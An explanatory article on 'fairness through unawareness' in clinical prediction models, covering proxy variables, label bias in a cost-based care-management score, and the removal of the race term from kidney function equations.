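# Fairness Through Unawareness in Clinical Models: Leaving Out Race, Sex and Other Sensitive Attributes, and Where That Protection Fails

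## What it means to leave sensitive attributes out of a clinical model

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a prediction model is fair if its inputs do not include sensitive attributes. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, ethnicity, sex or disability, that is morally or legally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. In medicine, the rule applies to clinical prediction models, which use facts about a patient to estimate, for example, the chance of dying in hospital or how well the kidneys filter blood. These models range from short formulas that a doctor fills in on a web page to machine-learning systems that draw on a whole electronic health record. An aware model includes the sensitive attribute among its inputs, and an unaware model omits it.

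Race was a common input to clinical formulas by the late twentieth century, and medical organisations began removing it in earnest around 2020. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) links the change to the unequal toll of Covid-19 and to the calls for reform that followed the murder of George Floyd. Computer scientists, who named this approach "fairness through unawareness", had by then criticised it for years. Their main objection is that proxy variables, alone or in combination, can wholly or partly reveal the removed attribute.

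### Where the idea comes from

An older name for the approach is "fairness through blindness", which *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) traces to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. As their title suggests, Dwork and colleagues proposed something else. Their principle is that any two people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar classifications. To apply it, someone has to supply a distance d(x, y) that states how far apart two people are for that task. The classifier may then treat them no more differently than the distance allows:

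D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, and D measures the gap between two such sets. The "awareness" in the title is knowledge of the distance between people, which is hard to obtain. For health care, Dwork and colleagues cited a cardiology project that looked for similar patients across heart scans, heart sounds and doctors' reports, but they added that it did not yet provide the distance they needed. They also listed practices that their framework would rule out, including redlining, in which a business refuses to serve a district, or serves it worse, because of who lives there. Another was discrimination through "redundant encodings", meaning other facts on file that reveal a person's group even when the field for it is empty.

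*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the formal definition that later papers cite. An algorithm satisfies fairness through unawareness if it does not explicitly use the protected attributes to make decisions. If A stands for those attributes and X for everything else known about a person, the prediction is a function of X alone. Kusner and colleagues credited the rule with "compelling simplicity" and then gave an example in which following it causes unfairness.

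Suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, for reasons unrelated to aggression, and have no more accidents than anybody else. An insurer that knows only the colour of the car will charge red-car owners more, and will therefore overcharge this group. An insurer that also uses race can subtract the part of the colour preference that goes with group membership and keep the part that signals aggression. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model, using colour and race together is equivalent to using aggressiveness itself. They consider a prediction fair if it would have stayed the same had the person belonged to another group, and only the pricing that includes race meets this test.

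The red-car example depends on knowing what causes what, which an insurer rarely does. The old case for race correction in kidney testing also depended on a causal claim. Developers believed that Black patients had more creatinine in their blood for reasons unrelated to their kidneys, so a formula without race would misjudge their kidney function. If that belief is true, the red-car argument applies, but if it is false, the correction adds an error to Black patients' results.

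Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, applied the definition to clinical work. They imagined developers leaving out the race variable when training an intensive-care alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They judged the method ineffective because race may be correlated with postcode, income or predisposition to disease.

### Four operations under one name

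"Removing race" can describe at least four operations, and they produce different numbers for the same patient.

Developers can drop the attribute and refit the model, estimating every other coefficient again from the patient data. The remaining inputs then account for whatever part of the group difference they can. Sometimes developers also replace the attribute with better inputs. MDedge reported that the developers of a calculator for urinary tract infection in small children replaced race with two medical facts, a fever of more than 48 hours and an earlier infection.

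A doctor can instead leave the race box blank in a formula that still contains race. Nathan Chomilo, a Minnesota doctor, told The Hospitalist (2022) that he offers his patients this choice every time he uses such a tool. But nobody has re-estimated the other coefficients, so the formula treats the patient as a member of its default group. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, describe a kidney equation that multiplies its result by 1.210 for a Black patient, so a blank treats every patient as non-Black. They also describe a heart-failure score that adds three points for a "nonblack" patient. If a blank adds no points, that score treats every patient as Black.

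Another way to remove a sensitive attribute is to average the separate values for each group into one, using the same proportions for every patient. In a refitted model, by contrast, the proportions vary with the patient's other characteristics. The American and European respiratory societies endorsed averaging for lung function in 2023. A clinical formula whose race term has been removed by refitting or averaging is called a race-free equation.

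An unaware model does not require deleting the attribute from the data, which goes further than any change to a formula. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes an arrangement in which analysts use demographic data offline to search for proxy variables and to train a separate adjusting model, while the model that makes the predictions never receives that data. A hospital that has erased the race column cannot do either, and cannot compare its model's errors between racial groups. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) draw a distinction that matters when reading studies, between leaving an attribute out on purpose and never having had it because the law restricted its collection or patients declined to give it.

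Vyas and colleagues, among the best-known critics of race correction, consider race vital in descriptive statistics, where it shows who is getting worse care, but object to its use in formulas that guide clinical decisions.

### The case for exclusion

Their catalogue, which they called partial, has thirteen entries in eight fields. One entry is the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean, which obstetricians used to counsel women who were choosing between labour and a repeat operation. Its inputs were age, body-mass index, earlier vaginal births, whether the reason for the first caesarean was a recurring one, and two yes-or-no questions, "African-American?" and "Hispanic?". A yes to the first took 0.671 off the score, and a yes to the second took off 0.680. A previous vaginal delivery added 0.888. The score is on the log-odds scale, so either deduction roughly halves the odds of success,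 lowering a 70% chance to about 54%. The study behind the tool had found that marital status and type of insurance were also associated with success, but the calculator included race and left those two out.

*Automating Racism*, an ethnographic study at four sites in 2019 and 2020, examined how clinicians used the childbirth calculator with patients. Clinicians who held to strict cutoffs steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic patients towards repeat caesareans. The study included 17 clinicians and 31 patients, so it can show how this happened but not how often. In 2021 researchers replaced the calculator with a validated version that does not use race or ethnicity, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Researchers remove race from childbirth calculator in effort to advance equity* (2021).

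At least four of the thirteen tools now exist in versions without race: the birth calculator, the standard kidney equation, the calculator for urinary infections in children and the lung function reference values. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that are also removing race. Clinics are changing more slowly, and McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. Eight institutions in a New York coalition chose to change their lung tests, but five were still planning the change in 2024, a delay the Digital Medicine Society attributes to the cost of updating hardware and software. Coalition members who took on the birth calculator found that hardly anyone there used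 it, yet race still influenced how clinicians counselled patients, an influence that revising a formula does not remove.

The simplest argument for leaving out sensitive attributes is that similar patients should get similar treatment. The American version of FRAX, a fracture-risk calculator, estimates a Black woman's risk at less than half that of a white woman with identical risk factors, which may delay her treatment for osteoporosis. Many people find this obviously wrong. When lay participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) devised their own fairness criteria, 18 of the criteria concerned which features a model may use, and ten of those kept certain features out of training. That study was not about medicine, so it is evidence only that the idea appeals to people. The argument also assumes that the same test results mean the same thing in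 both women, while a race correction rests on the claim that they do not.

A second reason for leaving race out is that the categories are crude, and even a statistically sound correction does harm when it is applied to the wrong person. US researchers typically use the federal government's five races and two ethnicities. Vyas and colleagues ask what a doctor should do with a Dominican woman who identifies as both Black and Hispanic. Applying both deductions in the old birth calculator would lower her estimate from 70% to about 38%. They also ask whether a patient with a white mother and a Black father should get the kidney correction, and they found no guideline on the question. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* points out that "Asian" covers Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Thai patients, among others. Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models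 Related to Health*, add that racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and that US administrative databases more often record the wrong race for non-white patients.

The most serious criticism of race terms is that they can make the effects of inequality look like biology. Most developers of these tools ran a regression, saw that race correlated with the outcome, and kept it in the model. Vyas and colleagues accept that this is statistically defensible, but they object to moving from correlation to correction, which usually assumes that race tracks genes. Genetic studies find more variation within racial groups than between them, and the racial differences in large datasets probably often reflect the experience of racism, including prolonged stress and its physical effects. If a group has worse outcomes because it received worse care, a calculator that predicts worse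 outcomes for its members may persuade clinicians to offer them less care. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator raises the estimated risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586% when the user changes the patient's race from white to Black, and its developers acknowledged that they did not know the mechanism. When other researchers tested a kidney stone score, they found that its race term had no predictive value.

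A defender of race terms can reply that a risk is just as real when its cause is social, and that a patient facing surgery has an interest in knowing it. This reply has force, and it shifts the dispute from the source of the estimate to its consequences. Race lowers Black patients' scores on the heart-failure tool, where a high score is a reason to give more treatment, and raises them on the surgical calculator, where a high score may keep a patient from having surgery. Vyas and colleagues therefore ask three questions about any race correction: whether the evidence for it is robust, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequities.

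A more defensive reason to leave out sensitive attributes is legal. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* takes two ideas from American employment law. Treatment disparity means formally treating members of protected groups differently; impact disparity means that outcomes differ between groups, even unintentionally. A hospital can answer a claim of treatment disparity by showing that race is not an input to its model, but this does not answer a claim of impact disparity. Some researchers try to avoid both with methods that use the attribute during training but produce a model that does not take it as an input.

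Another argument for leaving race out is trust. Chomilo says that almost all his patients appreciated being told that race had changed their kidney score. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* cites a 2020 survey in which Black and Hispanic adults reported unfair treatment in health care more often than white adults did. A race question on a form gives them another reason for suspicion. But Chomilo's account is one doctor's impression, and it supports telling patients how race is used at least as much as it supports leaving race out.

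None of this predicts how removing a race term will affect patients. Horsfall and colleagues report that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed the literature in 2024 and concluded that the benefits and risks depend heavily on the clinical context. In guidance known as GUIDE, a panel of 14 experts and stakeholders warned against removing race before examining the effect on a model's accuracy and fairness. Much of the dependence on context follows from arithmetic.

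### What an unaware model predicts

Let Y be the outcome, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so that its average is a risk. Let X be everything the model receives, and let a stand for each group in turn. With enough data and a flexible enough form, an unaware model approaches

E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(a | X) · E[Y | X, a]

A patient's predicted risk is the average of the different groups' risks at the same X, weighted by each group's share of the patients with that X. A simple regression only approximates this average, but the groups' risks and shares shift its predictions in the same direction.

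How much a model's predictions change when a sensitive attribute is left out depends on two things. The first is the gap between the groups' risks among patients with the same remaining inputs, X. If there is no gap, leaving the attribute out changes nothing. The second is how well X predicts the group, because the unaware model averages the groups' risks, weighted by how likely a patient with that X is to belong to each group. If X is unrelated to group, the weights are the same for every patient. If X identifies the group exactly, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the unaware model makes the same predictions as the aware one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures how well X predicts the group by training another model to guess the sensitive attribute from X. It scores that model by the AUC, the probability that it ranks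 a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models on computer-generated patients, excluded 15 sensitive attributes from three kinds of model and still found disparities, which arose through features correlated with group. Because the patients were generated, the audit can show that this mechanism exists but not how large its effect would be in a real hospital.

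In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patients with the same clinical profile, 800 belong to group A and have a 6% risk, while 200 belong to group B and have a 12% risk. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 7.5%. This is the decision threshold, the value at which treatment, referral or priority changes. An aware model, which includes group membership, predicts 6% for group A and 12% for group B, so doctors treat everyone in B. An unaware model, which leaves it out, predicts the same risk for all 1,000 patients, 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 12% = 7.2%. Doctors therefore treat no one, including the 200 patients in group B, whose risk is far above the threshold.

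Adding the patient's postcode to the model can restore most of the excluded information and benefit group B, even if living in a particular postcode has no effect on risk within either group. In this example, 90% of B and 10% of A live in one postcode. Of the 260 patients there, 180 (69%) belong to B, so the model predicts a risk of about 10.2% for each resident. Of the 740 patients elsewhere, only 20 belong to B, so their predicted risk is about 6.2%. Doctors now treat 180 of the 200 patients in B, along with 80 in A whose risk is only 6%.

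The other operations would give different results. Leaving the race box blank in a formula that defaults to A gives everyone 6%. Averaging the two groups with equal weight gives everyone 9%, and doctors would treat all 1,000.

### Five ways to check the result

Whether 7.2% for everybody is fair depends on the fairness criterion. Calibration within groups means that among patients of each group given a risk of 10%, about 10% have the outcome. Another criterion compares the false negative rate between groups, which is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model marks as low risk. Independence requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Separation requires this only among patients with the same actual outcome, so that false negative rates, for example, are equal. Sufficiency requires that patients with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever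 their group. Calibration within groups also requires the score to match that rate.

When the outcome is more common in one group, a model calibrated within groups must give that group higher predictions on average, which violates independence. Unless its predictions are perfect, its errors will also fall unevenly across groups, which violates separation. Even perfect predictions would violate independence unless the outcome were equally common in every group. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict and credits it largely to work by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016.

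Of the 1,000 patients, about 48 in A and 24 in B will have the outcome. The aware model is calibrated within groups, but it marks all 48 in A as low risk and none of the 24 in B, so its false negative rate is 100% in A and 0% in B. The unaware model without postcodes satisfies independence and separation exactly, but only because it misses everyone, with a false negative rate of 100% in both groups. It fails on calibration because it estimates a 7.2% risk for people in B when their risk is 12%. Adding the postcode changes its false negative rates to 90% in A and 10% in B.

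An equal error rate can therefore be worthless, and a developer has to choose a criterion with the use in mind. *Towards Fair Predictions* prefers separation where care is scarce, arguing that people with comparable need should have comparable chances of getting priority. GUIDE's panel distinguishes such rationing from tools that help a patient and doctor decide together, where the main worry is that the estimate is less accurate for some groups than for others. A woman choosing between labour and surgery, for example, most needs an estimate that is accurate for people like her.

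### When the records are wrong for one group

Everything so far assumes accurate records. Suppose doctors miss most of the diagnoses in group B, so that its recorded risk is 4% although its true risk is still 12%. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs systematically between groups. The aware model learns the error and predicts 4% for B. The unaware model predicts 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 4% = 5.6% for everyone, which is still too low for B but closer to the truth because the better-diagnosed group raises the average. Here, excluding the attribute helps the group it harmed before. Including the postcode undoes most of that benefit, because the predicted risk falls to 4.6% for its residents, who include nine-tenths of group B.

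| Model and patients | Prediction with accurate records | Prediction when B's diagnoses go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aware, group A | 6% | 6% |
| Aware, group B (true risk 12%) | 12% | 4% |
| Unaware, everyone | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Unaware with postcode, residents | 10.2% | 4.6% |
| Unaware with postcode, everyone else | 6.2% | 5.9% |

None of the figures in the last column reaches the 7.5% threshold, so the differences between them matter only if the threshold is lower or if a clinic treats the patients with the highest scores first. With a threshold of 5%, the aware model selects all of group A for treatment and none of group B. The unaware model selects everyone, and the version with postcodes selects 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

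An ordinary audit would not catch the fault, because the aware model's 4% for group B is perfectly calibrated against the records. An audit would also miss the fault in a model with a proxy label, a measurable outcome that the model predicts in place of the one that matters. For example, a widely used American score predicted the cost of care instead of illness and ranked Black patients too low.

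Ceccon and colleagues tested such combinations on seven datasets, two of them medical (chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions). In the training data, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones and varied how strongly the inputs revealed the group. In other runs, they removed members of the group from the training data. They left the test data unchanged to compare the predictions with the original labels. Removing people did less damage than researchers had assumed. Label bias combined with proxy variables did far more, shown in the table as the fall from 5.6% to 4.6%.

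## A care-management score that left out race and still favoured White patients

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are scarce, so health systems buy scores that predict which patients will need the most care. By the industry's estimate, such scores ranked roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. Outsiders can rarely examine these scores, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could study a widely used one because they had its inputs, its predictions, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health records. The score left out race, yet it ranked Black patients below White patients who were equally sick.

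### How the score chose patients

The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. The score used each patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, all taken from the previous year's insurance claims. Obermeyer and colleagues state that it "specifically excludes race". The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent background information to the patient's primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

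At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. These measurements are a useful check on the condition counts, which include only diagnosed conditions.

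Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with 1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those whom the score automatically identified, so comparing these shares alone would not have exposed the problem and might even have suggested that the programme favoured them.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They compared White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure needs careful interpretation because the simulation never gave a place to a White patient below the threshold, however sick, and because it used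 patients' actual illnesses, information that no model has in advance.

### Why accurate cost predictions misjudged illness

The developer had trained the score to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, so cost served as a proxy label for the need for care. The score predicted costs well. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A check of calibration against costs within each group would have found almost nothing wrong.

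Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year, or $1,144 less when Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific conditions. Black patients' costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and discrimination and mistrust can also keep people away from doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

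This is label bias. The hospital recorded costs correctly, but as a measure of illness they were too low for Black patients.

Suppose, for illustration, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, and that the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,500. A White patient with four conditions costs $8,000 and gets a place, but a Black patient with four conditions costs $6,000 and would need a fifth to qualify. This would happen even if the model predicted cost perfectly, so making it more accurate cannot remove the disparity.

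Hiding race would help if the number of conditions were the only input. If a fifth of the patients with four conditions are Black, an unaware model predicts 0.8 × $8,000 + 0.2 × $6,000 = $7,600 for all of them, and everyone gets a place. But the commercial score also used the previous year's costs. If the White patient cost $8,000 last year and the Black patient $6,000, a model can predict the same amounts again without knowing anybody's race. This can happen even if past costs don't identify who is Black, because they reflect the difference in spending. Procedures and prescriptions can have the same effect, since they record the care a patient received, which may be less than the patient needed.

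The hospital's figures fit this explanation. If the score had not reflected the spending gap, Black patients would have cost less than White patients with the same score, but they cost slightly more. The remaining inputs had apparently accounted for the gap already, so adding race would probably have changed the predictions very little. Obermeyer and colleagues did not build a version with race, so their study does not show how much difference leaving race out made.

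### Changing the label

Predicting cost was a defensible choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurance claims record costs in detail, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used scores by how well they predicted costs. But care management mainly works by preventing the crises that send people to hospital, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three new models in the same way, all without race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

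| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of everyone's costs | Group's share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, to 26.7%. Patients in the new group accounted for about 40% more of the illness but about a quarter less of the spending. The 26.7% is a better guide than the simulated 46.5% to what a working model could achieve, because this model had to predict illness from the previous year's data.

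Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3%, and chance could easily explain a difference that small. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have made it 26.9%.

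When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the training process and the existing inputs, which excluded race, but changed the label from cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This change reduced the excess to 7,758 conditions, a drop of 84%.

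Chronic conditions are also a proxy label. Patients who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones a programme can help most. The second problem is hard to solve with historical records alone, because it requires estimating how the same patient would have fared with and without the extra care.

### When leaving out a feature improves the prediction

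Sometimes cost is the only outcome available, but a developer can still choose the inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the usual advice, to include every input that might be informative, can fail when the label is biased.

Let Y be the true outcome, such as illness, and Y′ the proxy label, such as cost. X stands for the inputs that the model keeps, and Z for a feature that the developer might leave out. Leaving out Z reduces the average squared error in predicting Y if the following two quantities have opposite signs, or if the first is zero:

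E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

Each measures whether Z rises or falls with an outcome among people with the same X. The result assumes that Z has a linear effect on the prediction and that including Z changes the prediction. Under these assumptions, a developer should leave out a feature if, after accounting for the model's other inputs, it is associated with higher values of the proxy label but lower values of the true outcome, or the reverse.

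Two patients may have the same medical bills for a year even though one lives much farther from a clinic. If distance discourages visits, the distant patient was probably sicker, having reached the same bill despite going less often. Distance then predicts lower costs the following year but more illness. A model trained on costs would use distance to lower this patient's score, even though the patient's health is a reason to raise it. Race can also predict lower costs but more illness if Black patients have less access to care.

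Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive the condition from a more general result that does not assume linearity. If Ŷ is the prediction from X and Z together, the change in squared error from adding Z is

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 · E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first two terms together are the improvement that Z brings in predicting the proxy label, which is never negative. The last term depends on the covariance between the new prediction and the true outcome among people with the same X. Adding Z therefore helps only if twice that covariance is larger than the improvement on the proxy label. Even when the covariance is positive, a feature can do harm if it is much more informative about cost than about illness. When the proxy label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, this problem disappears and more information is generally better.

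In practice, a developer can calculate how Z relates to the proxy label but usually not how it relates to the true outcome. In a second example, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests to predict new arrests as a proxy label for new crimes. They had no record of undetected crimes, so they simulated them. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened the predictions if they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

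The care-management data contain both costs and illness, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did not need to simulate the true outcome. They used the version that Obermeyer's team had released to the public, which contains computer-generated patients with statistical patterns similar to those of the real ones. They trained two models to predict future costs. The larger used 150 predictors, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race, while the smaller used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model would have enrolled more high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

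The comparison is good evidence that removing inputs can improve a model with a biased label, but weak evidence about removing race. The smaller model excluded past costs as well as all the demographic variables, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did not report the effect of each exclusion separately. Removing past costs is the more likely source of the gain, because the commercial score had already excluded race but kept past costs, and it ranked Black patients too low. The data were synthetic, so the size of the improvement might differ among real patients.

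Ceccon and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from experiments with corrupted labels, finding that removing features correlated with the group could reduce the harm when the inputs revealed a lot about group membership. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) goes further and replaces the raw inputs with features built from experts' criteria for the outcome that matters, which gives a model less opportunity to learn the bias in its labels.

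### What happened to cost-based scores

After the study appeared, New York regulators wrote to Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed the score. They asked the company to stop using the score or provide evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

More than four years later, in February 2024, Obermeyer testified that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the score, but that it was "not totally clear" which version the company was selling. The transcript in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026) also records him as saying that none of the companies with such scores had publicly disavowed them, and that he had seen no evidence of their withdrawal. Obermeyer is a well-informed critic, but his testimony is not a survey of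 what hospitals were using, and the lack of public information is part of his complaint.

In his written testimony *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) proposed that public insurance programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers say exactly what they predict. A company could not then sell a cost prediction as a prediction of "health needs", as many did. Independent evaluators would test the predictions against the stated target, overall and within protected groups. They would not need to inspect the inputs, so leaving race out of a model would count neither for nor against it. Obermeyer disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such evaluations free of charge.

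### How to look for label bias

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, warn that no basic check reveals a badly chosen label. They advise organisations to write down the ideal target, meaning what the decision-maker needs to know, and compare it with the variable the model predicts. Checks against the outcome can, however, reveal an input that is less accurate for one group, if the outcome itself is sound. In their work with dozens of health-care and other organisations, they found that poorly chosen labels caused bias more often than such inputs did, though this may not hold for medical models in general.

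Researchers have since built tools that automate part of the search. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents one called AEquity. It trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' data, and uses the learning curve to estimate how much data each group would require. If the estimates differ between Black and White patients with the same label, the label may apply to different kinds of patients in each group. In a sample of 1,024 patients from the care-management data, the estimates clearly differed by race among those at high risk of large total costs or large avoidable costs. Among those at high risk of active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. Ordinary accuracy checks had missed this because models predicted all three labels about equally well for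 both races.

Researchers already knew the answer in this test case. Among lower-risk patients, AEquity detected differences under all three labels, though they were smaller for chronic conditions. AEquity can help a developer choose between candidate labels, but a label that was equally wrong for both groups could still pass.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for cases where nobody can observe the true outcome. It checks whether a model predicts acceptable stand-ins for that outcome better than it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race, which Coston treats as inconclusive, not as proof of a fault. Coston did not apply the test to health data. The care-management score might well have passed, since a model can predict cost far better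 than it predicts race and still underestimate how ill Black patients are.

An audit can be more specific when an independent measure of illness exists. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort patients into "pockets" of people whose characteristics predict the outcome similarly, then compare predictions with outcomes inside each pocket. They applied this to the synthetic care-management data after converting the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no error when they looked at all patients together, but the converted score predicted too little illness in the sickest pocket, which held a third of the records, and too much elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that pocket, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. The disparity therefore came partly from an error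 that affected all of the sickest patients and partly from a difference between Black and White patients with similar characteristics.

If there is no such measure, a developer can try to model the error itself. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) adds a model of how the true outcome produces the proxy label. For a care-management score, this could include an estimate of how much less a health system spends on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The method can correct the predictions if there is good outside evidence about how the outcome and the label are related. If that evidence is weak, a developer can still use the method to see how much the predictions change under different assumptions, which may be enough to show that cost data cannot support the decision.

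## Kidney function equations after the race term was removed

Kidney equations avoid the main fault of the care-management score because their developers fitted them to directly measured kidney function rather than to a proxy such as cost. Apart from race, their only inputs are a blood result, age and sex, which reveal little about a patient's race. Removing race therefore changes the results for both Black patients and everyone else.

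### From creatinine to a treatment decision

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. The estimate (eGFR) is given in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres.

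Creatinine also depends on muscle mass, which causes a separate problem for women in liver transplant scoring. Kidney equations include age and sex partly to account for differences in muscle mass. The first widely used equation, published in 1999, included race for the same reason, and its developers wrote that Black people had more muscle on average. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call that claim a misconception in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Black participants in the early studies did have higher creatinine at a given GFR, but the developers' explanation was weak.

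An eGFR that overestimates kidney function can delay a patient's diagnosis, referral to a specialist and eligibility for a transplant. A healthy young adult has an eGFR above 90. A result that stays below 60 for three months indicates moderate to severe chronic kidney disease, and doctors consider referral to a kidney specialist as the number falls towards 30. American patients can start to accumulate time on the transplant waiting list when their eGFR is 20 or below, or when they start dialysis, by which point their kidneys have failed. Time on the list largely determines who is offered a kidney first.

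### The 2009 and 2021 equations

The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, a research group known as CKD-EPI, published the equation that most American laboratories used before the change. QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)* gives it as:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

The group's replacement, in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, is:

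eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. Only one of the "min" and "max" terms affects the result for a given patient, so the curve bends at κ. The exponent α applies when S is below κ. It was −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men in the 2009 version, and is −0.241 and −0.302 in the 2021 version.

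For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4, S/κ is 1.556. The 2009 equation gives 141 × 0.586 × 0.656 = 54.2, or 62.8 after multiplying by 1.159 if he is Black. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.588 × 0.689 = 57.5 regardless of race.

| 60-year-old man, creatinine 1.4 | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 63 | 58 |
| Not Black | 54 | 58 |

The old race factor was equivalent to reading a Black man's creatinine as 1.24 instead of 1.4. Without it, his estimated kidney function falls below 60, which means he has chronic kidney disease if the result persists. A non-Black man with the same creatinine keeps the diagnosis, but his estimate is slightly higher than before.

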